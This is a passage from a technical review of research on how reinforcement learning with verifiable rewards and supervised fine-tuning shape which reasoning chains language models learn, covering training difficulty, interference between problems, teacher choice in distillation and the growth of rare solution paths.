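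The SFT models make a poor comparison because training had moved their weights much further. In one of them, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, only 2.8% of the stored weights were the same as before training, compared with 45% to 80% in the RL models. A straight-line approximation generally gets worse with distance, whatever the training method. Two of the RL runs also started from that distilled model, so they stayed close to a model that SFT had already changed drastically rather than to the pretrained one.

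Nguyen and colleagues also treat the large share of unchanged weights as a sign of lazy training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, trace most of it to rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, which is so coarse that a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's size can disappear. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity went away. (They also report 0.6% unchanged weights for the second SFT model, where Nguyen and colleagues list 69.5%. The higher figure matches the RL model that developers later trained from it, so it is probably a copying error.)

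Zhu and colleagues found that pretraining influences which weights RL changes. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. However, the overlap between runs doesn't imply a limit on which problems the model can learn.

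### Training on easy or hard problems only

Nguyen and colleagues tested that limit by varying the training problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. They discarded the problems that the trained model never solved and sorted the rest by how often it solved them. They then trained fresh copies of the original model on individual subsets for 512 steps, without a KL penalty.

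Training on the hard subsets barely raised accuracy even on the training problems, but pass@128 on separate benchmarks held up better than after training on easy problems or the full dataset. Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Pass@128 (%) | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.77 | 53.91 | 94.31 |
| Qwen, full dataset | 67.87 | 48.83 | 93.24 |
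| Qwen, hard only | 69.87 | 52.98 | 94.51 |
| Qwen, easy only | 66.38 | 49.18 | 92.47 |
| Llama, before training | 61.01 | 51.37 | 91.30 |
| Llama, full dataset | 50.36 | 51.04 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard only | 57.8 | 51.61 | 89.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that hard problems expand what a model can solve. They ran each setting once, the gain of 0.2 points on MATH-500 amounts to one problem in 500, and the Llama model trained on hard problems ended up below its starting point on two of the three benchmarks. The results better support the weaker claim that hard problems reduce coverage less than easy ones do.

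Training for longer on hard problems, up to 2,048 steps, lowered pass@k, and accuracy on MATH-500 also fell as the model got worse at easier problems. Meanwhile, pass@128 kept rising on problems that the original model had never solved. Some of these successes may not require learning, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts. But chance can't explain a steady rise during training, and training on the full dataset didn't produce the same rise.

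Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found a similar contrast with the same Qwen model and dataset. They classed a problem as easy if 9 to 11 of 12 attempts succeeded, medium if 5 to 8 did and hard if 1 to 4 did. They trained on 1,400 problems of each kind, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers. Larger groups raised average accuracy slightly in every case. They lowered pass@256 with easy problems and raised it with hard ones, while groups of 8 gave the best pass@256 with medium problems.

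Yu and colleagues attribute this to the number of answers per problem, but their design also changed the length of training. They kept 256 answers in each batch and went through the data five times, so larger groups meant fewer problems per batch and more updates. Groups of 4 had about 110 updates, and groups of 16 had about 440. Their results may therefore show that coverage falls with longer training on easy problems but rises with longer training on hard ones, at least up to about 440 updates. That would fit Nguyen and colleagues' runs, where the decline on hard problems came after step 512.

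Other researchers disagree about which problems help most. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that hard examples beat easy ones, often by more than 30 percentage points. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds medium problems best and hard ones worst. In one comparison, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2% after training on the full dataset and 65.0% after training on hard problems alone.

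Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definition of "hard". The second study counted a problem as hard if the starting model failed it in all eight attempts, whereas Yu and colleagues required at least one success in twelve. GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With 16 answers per group, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces such a group 81% of the time, but one that it solves 0.1% of the time does so only 1.6% of the time. The few rewards on extremely hard problems can also go to guesses. On one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and received full reward. The second study also measured accuracy, which can fall while coverage rises.

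### How training on one problem affects another

The dot products in the neural tangent kernel also describe how problems interfere with each other. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derive the effect of one small policy-gradient update on answer $y$ to problem $x$ on the probability of another answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

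Rewarding $y$ also makes $y'$ more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions.

The decimal example shows how this can harm a rare path. Suppose the model uses the same two scores on both kinds of question, again with 90% for the digit comparison and 10% for the calculation. The gradient is then (0.1, −0.1) for the digit comparison and (−0.9, 0.9) for the calculation. Their dot product is −0.18, so each reward for comparing digits on a plain question makes the calculation less likely on the sums question, which requires it.

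Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for such interference in practice by training language models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracking the probability the models gave to correct solutions written by the base model. That probability fell during training, and average pass@256 over four benchmarks dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. The two declines were correlated across pairs of checkpoints, but the correlation does not show which decline causes the other. A model that merely settled on one way of wording its solutions would also give less probability to the base model's solutions.

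Their clearest example is the Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science questions. During training, the model gradually stopped using code, even on Minerva. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. This looks like the mechanism Bu and colleagues describe, in which the path that works best on the training set spreads to problems where another works better.

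Training on easy problems can also directly impede learning on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mixture of 256 easy problems and 256 hard ones, counting a problem as hard only if the model had failed it 128 times. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model then levelled off at a lower success rate than when it trained on the hard problems alone. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a related easy problem of similar difficulty interfered less. Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, meaning that training keeps improving performance on problems where the model already earns rewards and stalls on other problems.

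### Choosing among patterns the model already has

If RLVR mainly reuses existing features, it should change how often a model uses each method more than how well the model carries it out. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. They compared models before and after RLVR, sorting solutions into patterns by, for example, whether the model checked each inequality as it went or only at the end.

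Training shifted the models towards the patterns with higher success rates. To measure a pattern's success rate, Chen and colleagues gave each model the opening of a solution in that pattern and let it finish. Training often left the success rate within a pattern about the same, most clearly on the number puzzles, though not on every task. A language model did much of the work of sorting solutions into patterns, and with coarser categories, a change of method could be mistaken for an improvement within one pattern.

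Their theory assumes that each pattern's success rate is constant. With a KL penalty, the best policy then has the same form as in Gai and colleagues' analysis, with a pattern's success rate in place of a chain's reward. Suppose the model uses a common pattern 90% of the time, with 80% success, and a rare pattern that always succeeds the other 10% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the best policy uses the rare pattern 94% of the time. The optimum therefore favours the more accurate pattern over the more familiar one, but training may take a long time to reach it.

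Chen and colleagues distinguish two regimes of training without the penalty. If the model's overall accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one, training converges quickly on the best. If the second-best pattern's success rate also exceeds the overall accuracy, the top two patterns compete in an "entanglement stage". Suppose the best pattern has a probability of 5% and succeeds 90% of the time, the second-best has a probability of 70% and succeeds 70% of the time, and the rest have a combined probability of 25% and succeed 10% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 56%. By the exact-gradient rule from the previous section, the second-best pattern's score rises at 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098, while the best pattern's rises at 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017.

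The best pattern is proven to dominate eventually, within a time that can grow faster than exponentially as its initial share shrinks. This is an upper limit, and the actual time could be much shorter. The theory also treats one question at a time, so each question could in principle end up with the pattern that suits it. For a model to lose a pattern that other questions need, there must also be interference between questions, as when the Qwen model stopped using code.

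### What happens to internal features

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also examines the model's features using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks internal activations into a limited number of active features, many of which researchers can interpret. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a model that had been through RLVR on the full dataset, then applied it unchanged to models trained on easy, medium or hard problems. Five features became more strongly associated with reasoning words only in training on easy problems, four only in training on medium problems, and 35 only in training on hard problems.

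This gives only limited support to the idea that hard problems force a model to develop new features. Many of the features that grew under hard training responded to surface details, such as the letters naming points in geometry or the code for subscripts, while features linked to reasoning often weakened. Medium problems strengthened features for drawing conclusions and checking proofs, and easy problems strengthened those for direct calculation and short answers. The autoencoder also has a fixed dictionary, so an "emerging" feature is one that became more active in reasoning. The model may already have had that feature, which lazy training would allow.

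### Does staying close to the start cause the failure?

Nguyen and colleagues' best evidence for a causal role comes from their long training run on hard problems, where the straight-line approximation began to break down as the model solved more of the problems it had never solved. But longer training could produce both changes without either causing the other, because more updates would move the model further from its starting point and give it more chances to learn.

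Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, suggest a common cause. They found that most weights move along nearly straight lines during RLVR, with a typical $R^2$ (a measure of fit, where 1 is a perfect line) near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for SFT. Small updates don't explain this, since it also happened with a learning rate ten times higher and in weights that changed by more than 5%. They attribute the linearity to noisy rewards, since a wrong final answer penalises good steps along with bad ones. Over many samples, the updates for frequent patterns add up, while noise obscures those for rare patterns.

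On that account, the same noise causes both the straight course and the failure on rare paths. When Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT, the median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58. This supports the link between noise and straightness but doesn't test the link to rare paths. They also prove that, if training is lazy, GRPO's update stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the successful answers at the start. In the previous section's example, with an easy path at 40% and a rare one at 4%, the easy path contributes ten elevenths of that average. Common paths therefore keep their advantage in sampling even if no features are missing.

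A more direct test supplies the missing successes without changing the training method. Qu and colleagues added the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem as a hint. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints, and never trained the model to reproduce the hints. Even without hints, the model learned to solve about 10% more of the hard problems than with standard training. The same model could therefore learn to solve at least some hard problems through the same kind of reinforcement learning once it could sample a correct answer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes sudden jumps after hundreds or thousands of steps on single hard coding problems. These could likewise reflect a long wait for usable successes or a slow change in features.

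Training the straight-line approximation on problems with hints would further separate these possibilities. If it learned the hard problems as well as the full network did, staying close to its starting point could not be what held the full network back. Pretraining may still limit what the model can learn on other problems. Qu and colleagues' procedure allowed for problems on which the model failed with every hint they tried, and a lack of suitable features remains a plausible explanation for any such failures.

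## The view that supervised fine-tuning learns predictable chains first

In SFT, a model doesn't have to sample a correct solution before it can learn from one, because the training data supplies the whole solution. SFT also never compares one chain's success with another's, so reward-based explanations don't apply to it directly. Even so, models learn some written chains much more easily than others, and their outputs are often less varied after SFT.

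### What next-token training aims for

Suppose the written solutions take a certain step with frequency $q$ at some point, and the model gives that step a probability of $p$. Averaged over the data, one SFT update changes the step's score in proportion to

$$q - p$$

so the score stops changing once the model's probability matches the frequency in the data. In the decimal example, the base model starts with the calculation 10% of the time. If 30% of the written solutions start that way, the calculation's score at first rises by 0.2 per example, and its probability settles at 30%. Nothing in this formula favours the path that is already more common.

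However, a network doesn't learn all patterns at the same speed. The speed depends partly on how much the preceding text determines the next step. If the next step in a solution is chosen at random from 12 equally good options, even a perfect model can give the chosen one a probability of only 1/12, so the loss for that choice can't fall below ln 12, or about 2.5. Different examples then push the weights in different directions, which adds noise to everything else the model is learning.

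### A longer trace that is easier to learn

Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, used a shortest-path problem to test the effect of predictability. Each graph had up to seven layers of nodes, with links only between neighbouring layers and a weight of 1 to 5 on each link. The model had to find the route from the first node to the last with the lowest total weight. Each training example contained the graph, a trace listing partial routes and their total weights, and the answer. All the traces were correct and differed mainly in the order in which they explored the graph.

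The efficient traces used dynamic programming. They found the shortest route to every node in one layer before moving to the next, and averaged 33 steps. The depth-first traces followed one route as far as it went and then backtracked. They averaged 58 steps, about 75% more, because they often had to redo work after finding a shorter route to a node. A third kind explored in random order and averaged 43 steps.

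Alberghi and colleagues trained separate transformers with 28.5 million parameters from scratch on 128 million tokens of each kind of trace. The depth-first model found the route with the lowest total weight most often, followed by the dynamic-programming model and then the random-order model. The depth-first model did best even though its longer traces meant it trained on about a third fewer graphs. When each model trained on about 200,000 graphs, the gap widened, and only the depth-first model generalised reliably to new graphs.

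They attribute the result to how predictable the next token is. Each step of a depth-first trace usually adds one node to the route just written, while a dynamic-programming trace jumps between routes. Suppose a layer has four nodes with three links each. The next link in a dynamic-programming trace is chosen at random from all 12, whereas the next link in a depth-first trace is one of the three that leave the node just reached. The average probability that the models gave to the next token was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for random-order ones, which matches the order of the models' accuracy.

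The models therefore learned the longer chain more readily. That chain wasn't easy in Bu and colleagues' sense either, since models trained from scratch have no base model whose tendencies could make it more likely.

Extra length alone did not help. When Alberghi and colleagues wrote every step of the dynamic-programming traces twice, the traces grew to 65 steps and accuracy fell slightly. This result also complicates their explanation, because an exact repeat is perfectly predictable and doubling every step should therefore raise the average probability of the next token. Predictability probably helps only when it comes from the steps that compute the answer. A cleaner test would use dynamic-programming traces that visit the nodes of each layer in a fixed order, since these would be both short and predictable. The experiment always used a random order within each layer.

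Each model was also trained on only one kind of trace, so most of the study compares how well models learn different chains and doesn't show one chain displacing another. The random-order model comes closest to showing displacement, because its data mixed both styles of exploration. When it always produced the most probable token, its traces averaged 62 steps, close to the depth-first length, and it found the optimal route 82% of the time. With moderate random sampling, the length fell to about 45 steps, near that of its training data, and accuracy rose to as much as 87%. The model had apparently learned the mixture in roughly the right proportions, and the bias toward long traces came from always producing the most probable token.

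### When the written steps contain errors

In another experiment, two ways of reaching the answer compete inside one model. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on chains such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

where the arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. The model can get the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or directly from the question, which takes two. They call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning. To find out which one a model used, they replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

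They then added errors to the training data. With probability $\varepsilon_1$, they replaced one of the two factors in the question with a random number, and with probability $\varepsilon_2$, they replaced the result in the written step. The final answer always came from the original problem. They varied $\varepsilon_1$ from 1% to 50% and $\varepsilon_2$ from 0.1% to 90%.

With no noise, both methods fit the data perfectly, and the models learned to use the written step. They still used it when the steps contained a few errors, even if the question was slightly more reliable. Above a critical level of step noise, which depended on the question noise, they began to ignore the step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute the initial preference to simplicity bias, since one operation is easier to learn than two. When the question required three operations instead of two, the models tolerated more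 noise before they began to ignore the step.

In a single training run with 1% noise in the question and 10% in the step, the model first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise. In a mixed phase that followed, it spread its probability over many numbers whenever the question and the step disagreed. Finally, it answered from the question and ignored the step. This gives a lower loss in the long run, because in about 91% of the cases where the two disagree, only the step is wrong. With 10% noise in both, the model stayed in the mixed phase, and with 10% in the question and 1% in the step, it stayed with stepwise reasoning.

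Here the simplicity bias favours the full reasoning, because skipping a step is the harder computation and the model learns it later. In Shah and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, the simple feature was the less reliable one. The language model still writes the intermediate step after it has stopped using it, so a reader of the chain might not notice the change.

Errors of this kind occur in real training data. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that had reached the right final answer and found four fundamentally flawed. A filter that checks only final answers would keep all ten. The noise experiments used tiny transformers on a single kind of problem, so whether such errors push large models towards skipping steps remains untested.

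### One demonstrated solution per problem

A training set usually contains one written solution to each problem, so $q$ is 1 for that solution and 0 for every other valid one. A model large enough to memorise the data can keep lowering its loss by moving all its probability onto the written solution.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that this confidence carries over to new problems. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@32 peaked early and then fell. They also drew 100 solutions to each test problem. As training went on, the solutions became more alike in their final answers, arithmetic operations and meaning, and converged towards a single chain for each problem.

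Dang and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, whose confidence often exceeds their accuracy. For simple linear classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent provably drives the probabilities to 0 or 1. They suspect that something similar happens in language models but do not prove it. The effect was milder in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek R1 to problems in mathematics, science and coding. Its pass@32 improved more slowly after a while but did not fall. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that reasoning training reduces variety, but its comparison covers only models trained with reinforcement learning and at most ten attempts, so it does not contradict the results on SFT.

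Some loss of variety is a natural result of getting better, because a more accurate model makes fewer different mistakes. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, separated the two effects by using board games, where a solver can list every optimal move. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on noughts and crosses and three variants on larger boards. For a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them optimal, a player who chooses an optimal move with probability $p$ can have an entropy of at most

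$$H^{\max} = h_2(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $p$. With seven legal moves, three of them optimal, a player who is right 80% of the time can have up to 2.4 bits of entropy. A perfect player can still have 1.6 bits by choosing equally among the three best moves.

The fine-tuned models ended up well below this ceiling. Most of the drop came in the first few passes over the data, before accuracy was high. Models that wrote out their reasoning before moving had the largest drop and chose almost the same move every time. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes choices more random, did little to reverse it. An increase from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the original model's entropy over whole games but only 0.09 to the fine-tuned model's.

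The comparison with the ceiling is somewhat unfair to the models. Sha and colleagues drew eight moves per position, so the measured entropy can't exceed 3 bits, while the ceiling can be higher on a board with 25 squares. This doesn't affect their comparison between the two training sets, which had the same positions and the same number of examples. The standard set paired each position with only the first optimal move on the solver's list, while the other set included all the optimal moves.

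Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more variety. The resulting models were often less accurate without written reasoning, but with it they were about as accurate on the training positions as models trained on one move per position, and they still varied their play. Much of the loss of variety therefore comes from the choice of demonstrations, as the $q-p$ formula would suggest. But training on all the optimal moves only partly restored variety, so the data may not be the whole cause.

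### Chains written in a familiar style

SFT data for reasoning often consists of solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher, which are used to train a smaller model, the student. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One teacher wrote long chains with frequent second thoughts, and another wrote short, direct ones. A student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0% on five benchmarks after training on the long chains and 34.2% after training on the short ones. A student with 32 billion parameters did better with the long chains, averaging 73.0% compared with 59.3% for the short ones. Among the Qwen students, long chains became more effective than short ones between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

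So the short chains were easier for small students, the opposite of the shortest-path result. In both cases, length may matter less than how well the student can predict the chain. A small model that specialised in mathematics lost less from long chains than a general model of the same size, so familiarity with the material may play a part. Evidence on length in general is mixed. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports that many researchers find longer chains better, while one group found that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length.

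Chandra and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by training a student model, Gemma-2-2B, on either human solutions or solutions written by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The student scored 17% on MATH-500 after training on the human solutions, 23% after training on model-written solutions with correct answers, and 19% even when the model-written solutions had wrong answers. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on both sets of model-written solutions, so the model-written text was closer to its own. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without adding detail, the student's score rose to 20%.

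But familiarity can't replace correct reasoning. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss on these solutions was just as low, at 0.59, but training on them alone lowered the score to 8%. On Countdown, a puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, the student scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. The paraphrasing result is also hard to interpret, because paraphrasing barely changed how predictable the text was. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87.

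Style matters partly because SFT's training signal is strongest on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability, whether they contain a key idea or a line break. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) examines places where the student strongly predicts one token but the solution contains another. These are common in solutions written by a teacher, even one from the same model family, and rare in the student's own. In mathematics they often involve spaces, line breaks, formatting symbols and digits. Much of the training signal can therefore go into copying the teacher's formatting.

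Small differences also add up over a long chain. During training, the student continues from the teacher's text, but later it has to continue from its own. If it departs from the teacher's style at 1% of steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a departure, and after a departure it is in a situation the training data didn't cover. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) therefore distinguishes correct chains from *reachable* ones, in which the student could plausibly have written every step itself. The mismatch can harm models that already reason in their own style. In work on web-browsing agents, *Weasel* (2026) reports that fine-tuning such models on another model's reasoning sometimes made them worse.

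### Why the lowest loss isn't always best

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 teachers and five students, and found that students can learn more from somewhat surprising solutions than from those they already find most likely. For Qwen2.5-7B, the solutions with the lowest average surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) led to a score of 47.6%. Somewhat more surprising ones led to the best score, 52.0%, and the most surprising to the worst of the six teachers compared in detail, 42.7%.

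Yang and colleagues argue that a good training solution contains tokens that are unlikely in absolute terms but still among the student's top candidates. They measure this by dividing the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals. A token with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6, so its ratio is 0.65 if it is the student's third choice and 8.7 if it is the fortieth. Lower ratios were associated with better students, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value. On this view, SFT can teach a hard reasoning path most effectively when the student already produces it occasionally.

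Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found an even clearer case of lower loss accompanying worse results. They collected solutions to the same set of about 500,000 problems from two teachers, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct answers. The loss on R1's solutions fell to between 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss, but all four students did better after training on gpt-oss's solutions. R1's solutions had given better results in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used only 5,000 problems.

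| Average score (%) | R1, 5,000 problems | gpt-oss, 5,000 problems | R1, 500,000 problems | gpt-oss, 500,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 40.7 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 15.2 | 29.5 | 50.5 |

The two studies used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within each study. The reversal could mean that models learn familiar chains faster but learn more from less familiar ones once there is enough data. That would fit the view that SFT learns predictable chains first, though it wouldn't imply that SFT learns only those. But the studies also differed in other ways, including how they selected the solutions, and neither varied the amount of data across this range.

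Li, Xi and colleagues attribute R1's low loss to padding. Its solutions often start on an alternative idea and then drop it, and they contain many tokens that the student predicts almost perfectly. The two teachers' losses were much closer, at 1.5 and 1.8, on words that mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Randomly deleting steps from R1's solutions hardly hurt the students, but deleting steps from gpt-oss's solutions hurt them badly. Predictable text, like the doubled steps in the shortest-path traces, lowers the average loss without necessarily teaching the student anything.

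### Where SFT and reward-based training meet

SFT can also use a model's own correct answers as its training solutions. If a model takes a correct path with probability $p$ and gets a fraction $V$ of its answers right, that path makes up $p/V$ of the new data. The average change in its score is then

$$\frac{p}{V} - p = \frac{p\,(1-V)}{V}$$

This is the exact-gradient update of reward-based training, $p(1-V)$, divided by $V$. If the model draws new samples after every small step, the probability of the common correct path grows faster than that of the others, as in Sinha and colleagues' equations. If the model instead trains on one large batch until it matches the batch's distribution, the probabilities of all correct paths grow by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. The reward-based accounts can explain this kind of SFT without an additional cause.

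Rewards and earlier habits can't explain the shortest-path and arithmetic results, because the models had neither. The preference had to come from the structure of the text and what was easy for the network to compute. Training on one fixed solution per problem is also enough, without rewards, to produce the narrowing in the experiments by Dang and colleagues and by Sha and colleagues.

The two kinds of narrowing can also happen in sequence. Dang and colleagues continued training their models with GRPO and found that pass@1 rose more slowly from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one with more varied outputs. *SED-SFT* (2026) likewise argues that lost variety limits what later reinforcement learning can explore. GRPO can reward a valid path only if the model still samples it.

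## The view that reinforcement learning can make rare paths common

Reinforcement learning can also turn a chain of thought that a model seldom writes into the one it usually writes, as long as the model still samples it occasionally. Several groups have proved or demonstrated this under particular conditions, which explain much of the apparent conflict with the accounts described so far.

### Rewarding rare steps for being rare

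*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats reasoning as a random walk between assertions. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect assertions within dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare links between clusters. The walk usually stays in one cluster for a long time before leaving it.

Suppose there are $K$ clusters of about $M$ assertions each, and the walk takes a rare link with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ when it stands next to one. For problems that need on the order of $K$ hard steps, Kim and colleagues prove that the expected solving time is, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to

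$$\frac{KM}{\varepsilon}$$

The walk spends roughly $1/M$ of its time at an assertion with an exit, takes that exit with probability $\varepsilon$, and must take about $K$ exits in total. With 5 clusters of 10 assertions and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, this requires around 500,000 steps. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 reduces the number to around 50,000.

Reinforcement learning can raise $\varepsilon$ once a search has found the rare links. The search runs several walks from the same assertion until they have covered the cluster. If a walk then reaches an assertion it hasn't visited before, it has probably left the cluster, and the search records that step as a rare link. A policy-gradient update rewards the recorded links and leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged. The whole search takes about as long as solving a single problem without it.

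However, the model in this proof earns a reward for taking a rare link, whether or not the link leads to a correct answer. Kim and colleagues compare this reward to the curiosity bonuses that some reinforcement learning systems use to encourage exploration. Rewarding rarity is safe in their setup because every step the pretrained model can take is valid. In a real language model, many unlikely steps are mistakes, and a reward for rarity would encourage those too. RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of rarity, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

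Looking for unlikely steps near a single chain isn't enough either, because a cluster can contain unlikely steps of its own, and from nearby these look just like the links between clusters. Kim and colleagues prove this for a harder version of the task, in which the model must also calculate a value that depends on the rare links along its chain. They show that a learner given only the chain and everything within a fixed number of steps of it, including all the probabilities, does almost no better than guessing if it learns from slightly noisy gradients for a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A learner that can search the whole map doesn't have this difficulty.

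### Rare chains that beat a guess

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers, and a rare path still became dominant. Their main task is parity, in which the input is a list of 1s and −1s and the answer is their product. A long response contains the running product, and a short one contains only the answer. For the list 1, −1, −1, the long response is 1, −1, 1 and the short one is 1.

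Each step of the long response is a single multiplication, which a model learns quickly from examples. Learning the parity of a long list in one step is extremely hard for neural networks, so the short responses remain guesses that are right half the time.

Suppose 10% of the pretraining examples are long. The pretrained model then writes a long, correct response 10% of the time and guesses the other 90% of the time. In STaR, a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model keeps only its correct responses and trains on them until it reproduces their mix. Out of 100 responses, 10 long ones and 45 guesses are correct, so long responses make up 18% of the new training data. In general, a share of $p$ becomes

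$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long response in every round, so 10% becomes 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%.

If the model always writes its most probable token, the change is abrupt. Long responses begin with the first number in the list, and so do half the guesses. After that number, the model can stop or go on, and going on becomes more probable than stopping once long responses make up more than a third of the total. This happens in the third round with a starting share of 10%, and would take nine rounds with a starting share of 0.1%. Going on after the first number is the only hard step in the long chain, since pretraining has already taught the model to carry out the rest.

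Tsilivis and colleagues prove the result for a series of linear models, using a reward that checks the whole response. In their experiments, transformers showed the same pattern when the reward checked only the final answer. The researchers pretrained models on lists of 50 numbers, with long responses in 25% of the examples. After about ten million examples, the models' most probable answers were still no better than chance. GRPO then raised accuracy to 100% with comparatively few samples, and the typical response grew from 1 number to 50. When GRPO started too early in pretraining, responses sometimes became longer without becoming correct.

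The results were similar for multiplying five-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. But with seven-digit numbers and written working in only 10% of the examples, the model never learned to do the working in pretraining, and reinforcement learning failed as well. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school problems, with written reasoning in 5% of the solutions. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned only on solutions with full reasoning. The model then kept improving and produced solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, so it was probably also drawing on what it had learned in pretraining.

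The rare path grows in these examples because it is more reliable than the common one. If the rare path is right with probability $a$ and the common one with probability $b$, each round of STaR multiplies the odds of the rare path by $a/b$. If the rare path is always right and the common one is right half the time, a rare path that starts with a 10% share passes 50% in four rounds. If they are right 95% and 90% of the time, it takes 41 rounds. Bu and colleagues rule out rare paths that are more reliable than common ones by assuming that a path's chance of being correct is proportional to its probability under the base model.

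Ordinary policy-gradient updates move in the same direction when the model has only these two paths. The more reliable path then scores above the model's average and the other scores below it, so their advantages have opposite signs. A third, unreliable path can change this by lowering the average, and the two better paths may then enter the entanglement stage that Chen and colleagues describe.

### When reinforcement learning shortens the chain

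The path that takes over is not always the longer one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, trained small transformers to add up lists of numbers, using chains that handled between one and several additions per step. Handling more additions at once makes each step harder, while taking more steps creates more opportunities for error. They model the accuracy of a chain with $N$ steps as

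$$A(N) = \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

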